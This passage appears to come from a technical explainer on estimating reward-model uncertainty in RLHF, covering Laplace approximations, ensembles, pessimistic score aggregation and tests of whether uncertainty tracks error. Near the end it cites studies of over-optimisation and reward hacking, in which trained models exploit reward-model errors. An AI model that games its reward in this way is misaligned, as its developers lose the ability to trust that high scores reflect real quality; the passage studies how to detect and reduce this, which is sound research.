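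The usual defence is to lower the scores of responses about which the reward model is uncertain. Subtracting the same amount from all 100 scores would leave the winner unchanged, so the penalty helps only if the uncertainty is larger where the errors are larger. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states this requirement for best-of-N as a penalty that is small for typical responses and large for atypical ones.

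One source of uncertainty is a Gaussian prior on the model's weights, which corresponds to a penalty on squared weights. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several methods, describes a version in which a network turns each prompt and response into a vector z and the reward is θᵀz. The prior on θ has variance 1/λ in every direction, where λ is now the strength of the penalty. A Laplace approximation gives a posterior with covariance H⁻¹, where H is the curvature of the negative log posterior. The variance of a reward is then zᵀH⁻¹z.

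The variance stays at 1/λ in any direction in which no compared pair differed, as with the broken meter. A designer who tuned λ for accuracy on familiar responses has therefore also set the error bars for unfamiliar ones. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) gives a similar formula for Laplace-LoRA, which applies the Laplace approximation to a small set of added weights.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses the approximation to decide which comparisons to show people. The approximation covers only the network's last layer, about 512 parameters, and treats the rest as fixed. If the fixed part maps a correct proof and a subtly wrong one to the same vector, the method gives them equal scores, with no uncertainty about the difference.

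Ensembles are the main alternative. The designer trains several reward models and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that the common ways of combining the scores are limits or approximations of one formula,

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original language model. For scores of 1, 2 and 6, the formula gives 2.78 when β is 10, 1.78 when β is 1 and 1.11 when β is 0.1, so it moves from the mean towards the lowest score. For a Gaussian distribution of rewards, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

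Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine the overall level of the scores, so each member of an ensemble can have an arbitrary offset. If one member scores everything 10 lower than the others, the lowest score nearly always comes from that member, and the ensemble is no better than a single model. Designers have to align the members' scores before taking the lowest.

### Whether the uncertainty tracks the errors

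*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) comes close to a direct test. The researchers used a "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained two reward models on its preferences from different random seeds, and measured how the two models' disagreement correlated with the gold score. On ordinary responses the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement barely predicted quality. On responses an adversarial model generated to cause disagreement, it was −0.70. The researchers conclude that high disagreement is a useful warning, but penalising it throughout training may just add noise.

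The gold score measures the quality of a response, not the reward model's error in scoring it, so these correlations are only indirect evidence about error. Searching for disagreement also can't find mistakes that both models share. For example, if human raters prefer confident wording, every member of the ensemble will learn to reward it, and adding members won't reveal the problem.

Results on over-optimisation are mixed. According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), Bayesian reward models from 2024 reduced it in best-of-N selection. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts rewards when ensemble members or human annotators disagree, and reports 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in gridworlds, which are far simpler than open-ended text. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies language models trained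 to reason, first on a fixed data set and then on new responses. It finds that more conservative training in the first stage, which keeps the model close to its starting point, increased reward hacking in the second.

We can check predicted rewards directly when the reward is something we can count. A process reward model scores each step of a solution by the probability that the language model will reach the correct answer from there. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) compares these predictions with how often the model succeeds, on problems like those in training and on unfamiliar ones. A developer can repeat this check for any new kind of mathematics problem by having the model finish the solution many times. This method would not work for learning how much the recipient of a condolence letter values tact over frankness, because generating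 more letters would not reveal that preference.
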